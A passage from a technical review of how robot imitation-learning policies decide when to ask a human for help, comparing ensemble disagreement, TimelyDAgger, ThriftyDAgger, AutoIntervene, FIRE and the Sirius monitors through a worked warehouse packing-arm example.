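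Later work cast further doubt on the assumption. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that it does not hold for image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a very large photograph collection. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024), disagreement shrank as models grew. This is a concern for robotics because recent robot policies are much larger than those of 2018.

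*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why the networks in an ensemble can make the same error. Common types of network extrapolate in straight lines beyond their training data, and networks of the same design tend to extrapolate in the same direction. The researchers trained an ensemble on a simple curve that falls with distance and tested it at distances outside the training range. Its average error was 2.42, and the disagreement between its members was only 9% of that. Different random starting weights do little to prevent the shared error, because it comes from the networks' shared design.

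The same thing happens on robot tasks. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) trained five copies of a policy that picks up a piece of candy and measured how well their disagreement separated safe moments from unsafe ones in 480 simulated runs. Disagreement scored 0.525 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the policy failed, the copies tended to choose the same wrong action. This could easily happen with the packing arm's caught box. Every demonstration shows the arm pressing down at that point, so all five networks may confidently press down.

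To save computing, engineers often let the copies share most of their network and differ only in the last part. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, studied such an ensemble, which predicts a four-legged robot's movements, and points out that its members can disagree only about information that the shared part passes on. If the packing arm's shared part has learned to keep information about carton edges and discard information about hands, because hands never mattered in training, its copies cannot disagree about hands.

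Singh also found that disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over forecasts of a hundred steps, but greatly understated their size. Only 4.6% of errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated model. Understating every error by the same factor would not harm a threshold learned from takeovers, because the doubts in the log would be too small by that factor too. But here the understatement grew with the length of the forecast, because errors grew faster than disagreement, and a fixed threshold can't correct for that.

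Networks can also disagree when nothing is wrong. If some operators turn a box clockwise to fit it into the carton and others turn it anticlockwise, the networks may split between two good plans. Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) tested this in *Diff-DAgger* with a simulated robot pushing a T-shaped block. They set the gate's threshold from the disagreement on the training data and ran 100 episodes per task. With one demonstrator, the gate asked for help in every failing episode, but also in 89% of the successful ones. With two demonstrators who rotated the block in opposite directions, it asked for help in only 29% of the failing episodes. The two styles had probably produced so much disagreement on the training data that the disagreement during failures no longer stood out.

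Lee and colleagues replaced disagreement with a check that needs only one policy. The program adds noise to the policy's planned action and measures the policy's error in removing it, which should be larger when the plan is unlike any in the training data. With two demonstrators, this check caught all the failing episodes, but it also asked for help in 48% of the successful ones.

### Moving the threshold after each takeover

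A threshold fixed at the end of training also can't respond to what happens afterwards. According to *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), a robot with a fixed threshold keeps asking for help with things it has already learned. Some recent systems still use fixed thresholds. *WISER-RL* (2026) hands control to a GPT model for the rest of the episode when disagreement crosses a threshold, but it sets that threshold using tests on successful and failed runs, not human takeovers.

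*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses each takeover to adjust the threshold for the next episode. Its policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One part of the model interprets these inputs and passes a long list of numbers to the part that produces the movements. The researchers record these lists during demonstrations and find the main patterns of variation. The gate's score is the portion of a new list that those patterns can't account for, so it is closer to a measure of novelty than of doubt. The starting threshold is a high quantile of the peak scores from successful runs.

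When the score passes the threshold γ, the expert takes control and finishes the episode. During the expert's first few actions, the program also works out what the policy would have done, and then picks a cue y:

| What the expert does first | Interpretation | y | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoes the robot's last movement | The robot asked too late | +1 | Goes down |
| Acts as the policy would have, without undoing anything | The robot asked too early | −1 | Goes up |
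| Anything else | Unclear | 0 | Stays the same |

The update is

γ_new = γ · exp(−βy),

where β sets the size of the adjustment. With γ at 10 and β at 0.1, a late call lowers the threshold to 9.05 and an early call raises it to 11.05. One late call and one early call cancel exactly, so the threshold stops drifting when the two are equally common. Sirius-Fleet has an adaptive threshold as well.

Zhao and colleagues judged the timing of a takeover by how useful it was as training data. In an early takeover, the expert spends effort on things the robot can already do, while a late one may miss the part the robot needs to learn. On a drawer task, they fixed the takeover at six different moments and collected the same number of expert actions for each. The retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over immediately and 78% when the expert waited until step 80.

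The main tests covered 11 simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and opening drawers. The researchers trained each policy under narrow conditions and then changed the position, pose or identity of an object. They used one model on all 11 tasks and two others on two tasks each, for a total of 15 settings.

They measure failure detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a score catches most failures with few false alarms. TimelyDAgger's score did best in 13 of the 15 settings. Its results ranged from 86.9% to 99.7% with the main model, but it reached only 61.3% with one of the other models on one task. These figures cover every possible threshold, so they evaluate the score but not the adjustment rule.

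The retrained policies also succeeded most often in 13 of the 15 settings. On average they completed 70% of attempts, compared with 52% for Diff-DAgger, 49% for training on full demonstrations and 47% for human-gated takeovers. The last comparison is weaker than it looks, because no people took part in the simulations. A program made all the corrections, and in the human-gated condition a rule triggered takeovers in response to failures, so they came late by design. Only one experiment isolated the adjustment rule, and in it policies did better on two tasks when the threshold moved than when it stayed fixed.

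None of the changed objects introduced a new kind of danger, and tests on entirely unseen tasks are a separate matter. The adjustment rule is worrying for the hand in the carton. An episode without a takeover leaves the threshold unchanged, so if the robot fails to ask and nobody is watching, the miss does nothing to correct it. If the threshold ever rises so high that the robot stops asking, no feedback will lower it.

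The same threshold also applies to every situation in a task. Suppose the packing arm calls ten times in a week about crumpled labels, and each time the operator does what the policy would have done. With β at 0.1, the threshold rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), for hands as well as labels. If the arm does call about a hand, the operator's natural response is to hold the arm still. That neither reverses the last movement nor matches what the policy would have done, so y is zero and the threshold does not change.

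## Asking within a budget, by novelty and predicted failure

An engineer who sets a threshold from past takeovers still doesn't know how often the robot will ask for help. With ThriftyDAgger, the engineer chooses how often the robot may ask, and the program sets the thresholds to match. Besides measuring novelty, the program estimates the chance that the policy will fail, because a robot can fail in situations it has met many times.

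### SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger

The line of work that led to ThriftyDAgger began with SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016) introduced in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained a policy to steer a simulated racing car from camera images, then trained a small classifier to predict whether the policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. Whenever the classifier predicted such a difference, the expert (here a program) drove instead. With SafeDAgger, even the first version of the policy drove its test laps without failing.

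SafeDAgger uses the same prediction to hand control back, so control can flip back and forth. LazyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, returns control only when the difference between the human's action and the policy's falls below a second, stricter limit. While the human steers, the program can measure that difference directly instead of predicting it. On three simulated locomotion tasks, LazyDAgger made 60% fewer switches on average than SafeDAgger. On a real robot that smoothed and folded cloth, it succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, and SafeDAgger succeeded in 2. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot didn't ask for help when it needed it, which a better rule for handing control back can't prevent.

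Hoque and colleagues argue in the ThriftyDAgger paper that a difference in actions is a poor guide to danger. An arm can cross empty space by many routes, so a large difference there may be harmless, but a difference of a few millimetres matters when the gripper closes on a jar.

### Two scores and two tests

ThriftyDAgger's novelty score comes from five networks, each trained on a different random resample of the human's data. The program computes the variance of each part of the action across the networks, then averages these variances. The variances of 0.8 and 0.4 in the earlier example give a novelty score of 0.6. Like HG-DAgger's doubt, the score stays low when the networks agree on a wrong action.

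The risk score starts from the chance that the policy will reach its goal from situation s if it takes action a:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γ^(t′−t) · 1_G(s_t′) ],

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q̂(s, a).

The sum runs over all steps t′ from the current step t onwards. The term 1_G is 1 when the robot has reached the goal and 0 otherwise, and the run ends at the goal, so at most one term is nonzero. The discount γ is 0.9999, so a success 100 steps away still counts as 0.99. Q is therefore close to the probability of success, and Q̂ is a network's estimate of Q.

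Nobody has to label risk by hand. The network's training target is 1 at the goal. At any other step, the target is γ times the network's own estimate for the next step, assuming that the policy chooses the next action. Training therefore spreads the estimates backwards from the goal. If the packing arm lowers a box from the same position in ten runs and two of them end in a jam, the estimate for that position should settle near 0.8, and the risk near 0.2.

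The network needs examples of failure, though, and takeovers prevent most failures. In the main simulated task, Hoque and colleagues therefore let the policy run alone for ten episodes after every 2,000 steps of training. These episodes show what happens when nobody takes over, which is missing from takeover records. Failures are harmless in a simulator, but Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* that letting the policy run alone may be unacceptable where failure is dangerous.

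At each step, the gate works as follows:

1. If the robot is in control, the program computes both scores. The robot asks for help if novelty exceeds a threshold δ_h or risk exceeds a threshold β_h.
2. If the human is in control, the program compares the human's action with the one the policy would have taken, and computes the policy's risk.
3. The robot gets control back only if the squared difference between the actions is below δ_r and the risk is below β_r.

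The limit β_r is the median of the robot's past risk scores, so the robot's risk must be no higher than is typical for it before it takes back control. The limit δ_r is the average difference between the two sets of actions while the human was steering. Suppose the arm asks for help at a risk of 0.7, and the risk falls to 0.5 as the operator works a caught box loose. With a single threshold at 0.6, the operator would lose control and might get another call a second later. With a median of 0.2, they keep control until the box is well on its way.

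### What the budget fixes

The budget, α_h, is the share of steps at which the robot may ask. The program sets each asking threshold at the (1 − α_h) quantile of the scores from situations the robot has already visited. With a budget of 1 in 100, 99% of past scores are at or below the threshold.

Suppose the packing arm's log holds 200 past risk scores, and the ten highest are

0.91, 0.88, 0.61, 0.60, 0.59, 0.58, 0.57, 0.56, 0.54, 0.52.

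A budget of one request per 100 scores allows two of the 200 scores to lie above the threshold, so the threshold is 0.61. The arm would have asked for help at those two scores, 0.91 and 0.88.

This calculation uses only the order of the scores, not which moments were dangerous, so the threshold is 0.61 in every case. With that threshold, the gate would have caught every dangerous moment if only the top two were dangerous, but missed eight if all ten were. If none were, both calls would have been needless. An engineer could replace the risk scores with random numbers and still meet the budget, so how well the method works depends on how good its two estimates are, as Gao and colleagues note.

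Even the asking rate is approximate. Each test has its own budget, and in the main experiment novelty triggered a switch at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, nearly 2% in total. Runs in that experiment took about 100 steps, so with a budget of 1 in 100 the robot asked about once per run. If the packing arm takes 100 steps per box, the same budget means a call for nearly every box. One call per 100 boxes would need a budget of about 1 in 10,000. In a log of 10,000 steps, only one score would then lie above the threshold, so the engineer would need a much longer log to set it with any confidence.

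### When conditions change

The threshold of 0.61 is a quantile of past scores, so a shift in the scores changes how often the arm asks for help. Suppose new lighting in the warehouse raises every score by 0.06. Eight of the same 200 moments now exceed the threshold, and the arm asks four times as often. If retraining instead halves every score, no moment exceeds the threshold and the arm stops asking, whether or not it has become safer.

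ThriftyDAgger recomputes its thresholds after every episode, which pulls the asking rate back towards the budget even when extra calls are justified. If a supplier switches to flimsier cartons and jams become five times as common, the arm asks more at first, but the threshold rises as high scores fill the log, and the rate drifts back towards 1 in 100. The robot also keeps asking at about that rate after it improves, because the top 1% of its scores still trigger calls. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* criticises preset rates for this reason. Its own gate, which learns from the gap between the robot's and the human's actions, did 40% better than ThriftyDAgger on the burden of human takeovers and learning efficiency in simulated tasks. Hoque and colleagues suggest varying the budget, for example by lowering it at night when fewer operators are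 available, but this would adjust the asking rate to staffing rather than to danger.

A fixed threshold at least lets the rate of requests for help vary with conditions. Zhang and Cho set SafeDAgger's threshold so that about 20% of the initial training examples counted as unsafe. On the test tracks, the expert then drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% of the time in traffic.

Some changes barely affect the scores. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) simulated an arm carrying a cup to a goal, then moved the expert's intended goal. The arm's inputs, which were its recent positions and the state of its gripper, did not reflect the change. EnsembleDAgger, with its fixed thresholds, kept the expert involved about 30% of the time. A gate that widened its uncertainty whenever the expert's actions differed from its predictions increased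 the expert's involvement from about 20% to 60%. When the researchers changed the arm's starting position instead, the two methods performed about equally well.

The second gate could react because the simulated expert also intervened at random on 20% of steps, whether or not the arm asked for help. If a warehouse decides that bottles must now stand upright, the packing arm's images stay the same, and a gate that receives expert input only when the arm asks has no way to learn the new rule.

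### How ThriftyDAgger performed

In Hoque and colleagues' main test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The policy received the arm's joint angles and the ring's position, not images. Each method started from 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps with human help. The researchers then ran each finished policy 100 times alone and 20 times with its gate active and a human available to help.

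| Gate | Successes alone, of 100 | Successes with help, of 20 | Takeovers in those 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 81 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 30 |
| HG-DAgger (a human watches throughout) | 57 | 20 | 23 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 27 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the novelty test | 49 | 12 | 12 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the risk test | 49 | 18 | 30 |

LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger asked for help about equally often, but the help barely raised LazyDAgger's success rate. This suggests that the timing of a robot's requests matters as much as their frequency.

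Without help, the two versions with one test removed each succeeded 49% of the time. Help raised success to 60% with only the risk test and to 90% with only the novelty test, so most of the gain from help in this task came from the novelty test. The gap between 18 successes with only the novelty test and 20 with both tests could be chance. The stronger evidence for the risk test is that removing it lowered the policy's success without help from 73% to 49%.

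Part of that advantage may come from learning from more human actions. ThriftyDAgger is slow to hand control back, so its policy learned from 6,840 human actions, compared with 4,392 for HG-DAgger and 3,623 for the version without the risk test. The gate also missed some failures during training, when the policy was weaker. Ten of its 86 training episodes failed, compared with none of the 83 episodes that a human watched.

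On a second simulated task, stacking blocks, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded 52 times out of 100 and HG-DAgger's 56. The researchers also tested both methods on a real surgical robot, which used camera images to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs. Without human help, ThriftyDAgger's policy completed 12 of 15 runs and HG-DAgger's completed 10. When a human could take over, both completed all 15, with six takeovers each.

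In the ten-person study, robots completed the most tasks with ThriftyDAgger, and participants also did best at their own work, a card game. They found 33 pairs on average, 58% more than with LazyDAgger, the next best method. Robots also waited less time in the queue for help, 26 steps on average compared with 37. Participants found constant watching and SafeDAgger more demanding and frustrating than ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger, and felt that SafeDAgger kept asking for help in very similar situations.

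More recent tests have been less favourable to ThriftyDAgger. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) used a real robot arm on four tasks, such as stacking blocks and taking bread out of a toaster. They retrained a large pretrained policy twice on human corrections and tested it alone over 20 runs each time. When ThriftyDAgger chose when to ask, success at stacking rose from 65% to 70% after the first retraining, then fell to 55% after the second. On the other tasks, success rose by 5 to 15 percentage points over both retrainings. Their own gate asks for help when progress on the task drops or stalls, as estimated from video by a general-purpose model. With that gate, success rose by 10 to 20 points on every task.

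Li and colleagues also report a return on human effort, which is the success rate with help divided by one plus the share of runs with a call. ThriftyDAgger's final score for stacking was 0.513, which over 20 runs is possible only with 20 successes and calls in 19 runs. The policy completed 11 of the 20 runs by itself, so at least ten of those calls were unnecessary. The progress gate's score of 0.643 implies calls in eight runs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this gate reacts only after progress has dropped or stalled, which limits its use where a failure is dangerous or hard to undo.

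### Where the risk score misleads

Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that the risk estimate is reliable only near the situations on which the network trained. The novelty test is meant to cover all other situations by calling for help before the risk estimate is used. But if a hand enters the carton and the five networks still agree, novelty stays low and the decision depends on a risk estimate trained without any examples of hands. Other kinds of novelty detectors can also miss a danger that looks familiar.

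The risk score can also be unreliable in familiar situations. Liu and colleagues ran ThriftyDAgger on four assembly and packing tasks and found that its estimate of success tended to rise as the task progressed, so a fixed threshold led to false alarms early on and missed failures towards the end. The novelty score also caused false alarms, mostly when the gripper was closing or opening, where the demonstrations varied. In their last round of packing coffee pods, the robot and human together succeeded 57.5% of the time with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 92.5% with the monitor built for Sirius.

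Even a perfect risk estimate would drift in this way. Suppose the packing arm grasps a box 90% of the time and then places it successfully 95% of the time. At the start of a normal cycle, its chance of success is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the risk is 0.145. Once it holds the box, the risk drops to 0.05. With a threshold of 0.14, the arm asks for help at the start of every cycle, before anything has gone wrong. If a corner then catches on the carton and doubles the risk to 0.10, the arm doesn't ask, because the risk is still below the threshold. The score combines the difficulty of the remaining work with whether something is going wrong now, and an operator can usually act only on what is going wrong now.

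### AutoIntervene

One remedy is to compare the robot with earlier successful runs at the same stage of the task. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) does this with a gate for policies that plan many actions at once. Its two-armed robot plans 100 actions at a time, or just over three seconds of movement. If someone moves the box during that time, the robot may continue with a smooth plan that no longer fits the scene.

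The gate keeps a memory of every run used to train the policy. For each moment, it stores a numerical summary of the images from three cameras and the next 40 actions. While the policy is in control, the gate makes this check five times a second:

1. It finds the 16 stored moments that look most like the present one. Similarity counts as the lowest of the three cameras' values, so a good match in one view can't hide a mismatch in another.
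2. For each arm, it picks the three of those moments whose actions are closest to the policy's plan, and averages their distances from it.
3. The larger of the two averages is the action risk, which the gate smooths over the last five checks. The average visual similarity of the same three moments is the visual support.
4. It rejects the plan if visual support is too low or action risk too high. After two rejections in a row, the operator takes control.

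Visual support measures the opposite of novelty. Despite its name, action risk measures how far the plan departs from what worked before in similar-looking scenes, rather than the chance of failure.

To keep to the right stage of the task, the gate searches only short stretches of up to 16 stored runs, and these stretches can move forwards but never back. This keeps the gate from confusing stages that look alike, such as an open carton before and after packing. The forward movement also helps detect a stuck robot. When the researchers lowered an object so that the robot kept missing it, the stretches eventually ran out, which counts as a rejection, and the robot called for help in all ten runs. With the stretches held still, it called in only 30% of cases. When the operator has control, the gate searches the whole memory, because the operator may have moved the task to another stage.

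Tang and Zhi recorded 36 demonstrations per task and held six back from both the training data and the memory. Before each round of use, they score the current policy's plans on those six demonstrations. They set the thresholds for asking to cut off the lowest 5% of visual support scores and the highest 5% of action risk scores. The thresholds for handing control back cut off the lowest 30% of visual support and the highest 30% of action risk, and the policy's plan must pass twice in a row. As in ThriftyDAgger, the robot has to do better to regain control than to keep it.

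ThriftyDAgger also uses quantiles, but takes them from everything the robot has done, including its failures, so its threshold rises after a period of poor performance. AutoIntervene takes them only from successful expert runs. If the robot starts to struggle, far more than 5% of its plans can fail the test, and the operator gets more calls. The operator's workload therefore has no limit, and a harmless change such as new lighting could set off needless calls until someone records new demonstrations. The 5% figure limits only false alarms on good runs and, like ThriftyDAgger's budget, doesn't determine how many dangers the gate catches.

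Tang and Zhi tested AutoIntervene on seven real tasks, including folding towels and packing boxes. After two rounds of retraining on the operator's corrections, the policies' average success rate without help rose from 30.9% to 80.0%. It reached 68.6% with manual switching, where the operator decided when to take and return control, and 56.0% with ten added full demonstrations instead. The operator was in control for an average of 122.9 seconds per task with AutoIntervene and 179.9 seconds with manual switching. Manual switching did slightly better on two tasks. These figures show that the gate collects useful training data, but they don't measure how well it protects a robot at work.

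A smaller test measured how accurately each method handed over control. In ten runs, the researchers moved a box by 5 centimetres just as the robot was about to open its lid, and in ten others they left it alone. AutoIntervene called for help in time in all ten disturbed runs, returned control correctly each time and never called in the undisturbed ones. A version of LazyDAgger caught four of the ten disturbances and raised false alarms in eight of the ten undisturbed runs. RND-DAgger, which uses a single novelty threshold both to ask for help and to return control, caught eight disturbances but raised false alarms in nine undisturbed runs. The test did not include ThriftyDAgger. With only ten undisturbed runs, AutoIntervene's actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in four.

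Removing one score at a time gave a result similar to the one in the peg task. The gate caught none of the ten disturbances without the visual support score. It still caught nine without the action risk score, but returned control correctly only about half the time. In both systems, the decision to ask depended mostly on novelty.

That is mildly encouraging for the hand in the carton, which should at least look unlike any stored scene. However, Tang and Zhi's handover tests used displaced objects, not people. Timing is the harder problem. A call counted as timely if it came within three seconds of the failed grasp, which is soon enough to save a box. The gate checks five times a second and responds only after two rejections in a row, so even if it rejects every plan from the moment a hand appears, it takes 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to respond, and the arm keeps moving in the meantime.

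## Training a classifier to foresee takeovers

ThriftyDAgger and AutoIntervene use takeovers to improve the policy, but not to learn when to ask for help. A gate can learn this from takeovers by training a classifier to recognise the situations in which people stepped in and, ideally, the moments just before. Such a gate should ask for help with the problems that operators care about, but it also learns to ask late where they stepped in late and to miss the problems they missed.

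### Telling the robot's steps from the expert's

*Fighting Failures with FIRE* (Ablett, Marić and Kelly, 2020) was an early attempt. Its system, FIRE, sorts the records into two pools. The expert pool holds the demonstrations, everything the human did during takeovers and the last step of each successful run. The other pool holds the steps the policy took by itself. A classifier called a discriminator learns to tell the pools apart and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. If the robot acts just as the expert would, the discriminator can't distinguish their steps and the score should stay at about 0.5. A lower score means the step looks like something only the robot would do.

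One low score is weak evidence of a coming failure, so FIRE halts the robot only after β low scores in a row. The human then says whether the robot was about to fail. If it wasn't, β goes up by 1. If the human has to step in for a failure that FIRE did not predict, β goes down by 3. β therefore stops drifting when there are three false alarms for every missed failure. The operator doesn't have to choose β directly, but someone has to keep watching the robot to notice missed failures.

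To test the predictions, Ablett and colleagues saved policies at several stages of training on three simulated tasks, such as pushing a block or placing an object on a plate. They ran each policy 200 times without interruption to see which runs failed. FIRE predicted failures better than chance in most cases. HG-DAgger's doubt score, computed from ten networks, did better in some cases and worse in others. Asking for help when either method raised an alarm worked at least reasonably well. The predictions did not consistently improve as the robot collected more data.

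FIRE was also slow. Judging by the average scores, β had to be at least 30, 35 and 50 on the three tasks for most predictions to be right. At ten steps a second, that is three to five seconds of low scores in runs that lasted seven or eight seconds. The way FIRE sorts the data may be part of the reason. It puts nearly all the robot's successful steps in the same pool as its failures, so the discriminator learns who was in control rather than whether anything was going wrong. If the packing arm lowers boxes a little faster than the operator does, every cycle will look suspicious.

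### Imagining the next ten steps

The runtime monitor that Liu and colleagues built for Sirius in 2023 learns from pre-takeover moments instead. It also looks for trouble in predictions of the near future, which should give the operator more notice. The monitor has four parts:

1. An encoder compresses the camera images and the arm's own position readings into a list of numbers called a latent state.
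2. A dynamics model takes the recent latent states and an action, and predicts the next latent state. It includes a random element, so the same starting point can lead to different futures.
3. The policy chooses an action from a latent state, whether real or predicted.
4. A failure classifier takes a history of states and actions and estimates how likely the robot is to be failing.

The policy and the dynamics model share the same latent states, so the policy can pick an action, the model can predict the result, and the policy can pick its next action from that prediction, without moving the arm. The monitor generates 200 futures of 10 steps each this way and applies two tests to them.

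The novelty test measures how far the predicted states lie from the nearest latent state in the human demonstrations. If the average distance across the futures exceeds 0.06, the situation counts as unfamiliar. Otherwise the monitor averages the classifier's output across the futures, and an average above 0.6 marks the present moment as failing. The monitor calls for help only when at least 5 of the last 10 moments are marked, which filters out brief false alarms.

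In the run with the caught box, predictions could give the operator earlier warning. The operator took over at second 40, so with a two-second window the classifier learns to recognise trouble from second 38. At the original Sirius's rate of 15 actions in about two seconds, ten predicted steps cover 1.3 seconds. With perfect predictions, the first mark would come at second 36.7 and the fifth at 37.2. That fifth mark would give the operator 2.8 seconds' notice, compared with 1.5 seconds if the classifier used only the present state. But the model would have to predict that the cardboard will buckle while the cardboard still looks intact.

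The classifier labels each moment as pre-takeover, ordinary robot action or takeover. Liu and colleagues separated pre-takeover from takeover because people often take over in the same situations in which the robot fails. Separating them made the classifier more accurate.

They also used balanced sampling, which shows the classifier each class equally often during training. Without it, a classifier could score well by almost never predicting the rare pre-takeover class. But balanced sampling changes what the output means. Take 20 runs of the packing arm, each 60 seconds long, in which one box gets caught and the engineer uses the eight-second window. Lowering the box takes up two of the eight pre-takeover seconds, or 25%. It takes up only 38 of the 1,182 seconds of ordinary robot action, or 3.2%. Leaving the takeover class aside, a balanced classifier would give lowering a score of

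25 / (25 + 3.2) ≈ 0.89,

although only 5% of the lowering moments came before a takeover. That is well above 0.6, so the arm would call in every cycle. With a two-second window, the pre-takeover class contains only the buckling, and ordinary lowering causes no alarm. Balanced sampling therefore removes much of the protection that many successful runs otherwise give against a window that is too long.

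### How closely the monitor matches its operator

Liu and colleagues trained the system over three rounds. A person watched the whole first round, because the classifier needs takeovers to learn from. In the later rounds, the monitor called the person, who watched for a while and took over only if it seemed necessary.

This arrangement corrects unnecessary requests for help better than missed ones. When the robot asks unnecessarily, the operator watches and does nothing, and the moment enters the next round's data labeled as ordinary robot action. A moment when the robot should have asked but didn't gets the same label, as any overlooked danger does, so the next round trains the classifier to repeat its mistake.

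The evaluation used three measures:

- Intersection over union (IOU) compares the stretches that the operator and the monitor each treat as failing. It divides the number of steps that both mark by the number that at least one of them marks. If each marks 15 steps and 6 coincide, the IOU is 6/24, or 0.25.
- Distance to the closest intervention (DCI) averages the gap from each takeover to the nearest predicted failure and from each predicted failure to the nearest takeover. Lower is better.
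- Normalised return on human effort divides the success rate by 1 + H/T, where H is the amount of human intervention and T is the total number of steps.

If H is the share of steps under human control, the last measure penalises human work only mildly. A person who steers every run successfully from start to finish scores 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, the same as a robot that never gets help and fails half the time.

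To measure IOU and DCI, the researchers had an operator watch every run and take over when necessary, then applied each gate to the recordings. They measured success separately, with the gates in use and about the same number of takeovers for each method. The table gives success in the third round.

| Task | Success with help: monitor / ThriftyDAgger | IOU: monitor / ThriftyDAgger | DCI: monitor / ThriftyDAgger |
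|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100.0% / 88.1% | 0.279 / 0.153 | 89.1 / 94.7 |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% / 77.5% | 0.317 / 0.044 | 30.1 / 60.7 |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 92.5% / 57.5% | 0.205 / 0.089 | 37.7 / 76.5 |
| Gear assembly (real) | 82.9% / 70.0% | 0.255 / 0.197 | 23.5 / 32.2 |

The monitor did better than ThriftyDAgger on every measure, but the stretches it marked overlapped little with the operator's. If the monitor and the operator mark stretches of equal length, an IOU between 0.205 and 0.317 means that a third to a half of each stretch coincides. Coffee pod packing had the lowest overlap but also the monitor's largest lead in success. This may be partly because overlap is a harsh measure for a gate. An alarm that ends just before the operator's stretch begins scores zero, even though it may have brought the operator to the screen in time.

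The comparison of success rates is also imperfect because the monitor started from a fully supervised round and ThriftyDAgger did not. Better early corrections may account for some of the monitor's lead. Two other gates, MoMaRT and PATO, ran on the data the monitor had collected, which helps separate the effect of the data from that of the gate. MoMaRT flags images that a model cannot reconstruct well. PATO looks for disagreement between policies and for widely differing predictions of the future. In the third round, their success rates were 70.0% and 87.5% respectively on nut assembly, and 80.0% and 78.1% on threading. The monitor's lead over them in simulation therefore can't come from its data alone. Liu and colleagues attribute MoMaRT's misses to the small size of the errors, since a part that just misses its hole changes very few pixels.

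As in the original Sirius study, only one person took part in each task, so the results may not carry over to a whole shift of operators. The tasks were also slow, and most mistakes were easy to undo by remote control. An operator could clear the packing arm's jams in the same way, but couldn't undo an injury if the arm struck someone's hand.

The researchers also ran the monitor on the two simulated tasks with each of its tests alone, and success was highest with both together. The novelty test detected scenes that looked broadly unfamiliar, and the failure classifier detected small errors at critical points that the novelty test missed. The predictions offer little protection for the hand in the carton. A dynamics model trained only on packing will probably predict ten more steps of packing, and the classifier has no class for a person in danger, so a call for help would depend mainly on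 the novelty test.

### One monitor for many tasks

A warehouse whose robots do many jobs would need a separate monitor of this kind for each job. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Sirius-Fleet, a system that shares one large world model between tasks. The model learns to reconstruct camera images and predict how they will change. For the real robots, it learned from 50 tasks. After training it stays fixed, and each task gets its own small failure classifier, which takes about an hour and a half to train. Sharing seems to improve prediction. On the five simulated tasks for which the paper lists figures, the shared model's error was 24% to 63% lower than that of models trained on a single task.

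The classifiers use the same three classes as before, and Liu and colleagues update the classifiers with takeovers from the latest round. These updates let a classifier adjust as the policy improves, since a grasp that used to be dangerous may now be routine.

The novelty test works differently. For each task, the program groups the stored latent states into clusters and measures how far a predicted state lies from the nearest cluster centre. The limit is a percentile of the distances in a set of validation data, and it depends on how often people take over:

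θ = 95.2 − 17.7 · e^(−3.2x).

Here θ is the percentile and x is the share of time that the robot works without human control. The paper's formula uses the human share instead, which would make the test strictest for the tasks that the robot does best. The paper's text describes the opposite, and its graph plots the curve against the robot's share.

For a task in which people steer 80% of the time, x is 0.2 and the limit is the 86th percentile, so about 14% of familiar states would lie beyond it. When people steer only 10% of the time, the limit rises to the 94th percentile and about 6% of familiar states lie beyond it. The robot therefore asks for help less often as it improves, which ThriftyDAgger's fixed budget does not allow.

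But a low takeover rate can also mean that the robot is failing to ask. If the gate misses problems while nobody is watching, people take over less, x rises and the limit loosens. The formula does cap this effect, since even at x = 1 the limit stops between the 94th and 95th percentiles, whereas TimelyDAgger's threshold has no ceiling.

The clusters carry a greater risk of missing new hazards than the earlier monitor, which compared each situation with human demonstrations. Sirius-Fleet builds its clusters from all the data collected in use, including the robot's own unsupervised runs. If workers reach into cartons several times and the gate misses them, it can start to treat hands as familiar.

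Liu and colleagues tested Sirius-Fleet with five operators on 12 groups of simulated tasks and 10 real tasks. People again supervised the whole first round. The robots and humans together succeeded more than 95% of the time in both settings. Over the three rounds, the policy's success without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% on the real robots. Sirius-Fleet did better than ThriftyDAgger on five simulated tasks when both had the same target rate of takeovers.

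On another set of five simulated tasks, the researchers compared the gate's alarms with an operator's takeovers. They report the match as a percentage:

| Task | Novelty test alone | Failure classifier alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a coffee mug | 85.1 | 87.0 | 99.4 |
| Moving an item from counter to cabinet | 43.1 | 56.2 | 73.7 |
| Turning off a microwave | 54.9 | 50.0 | 74.5 |
| Turning off a tap | 11.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 |
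| Opening a double door | 42.8 | 63.3 | 78.4 |

The failure classifier alone beat the novelty test alone on four of the five tasks. In ThriftyDAgger and AutoIntervene, by contrast, the novelty test contributed most. The difference makes sense because the target here was an operator's takeovers, which the classifier learns to predict. The benefit of combining the tests is harder to judge. If the percentage measures only how many of the operator's takeovers the alarms cover, adding a second source of alarms cannot lower it, no matter how many needless requests for help it adds.

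### Leaving out the doubtful moments

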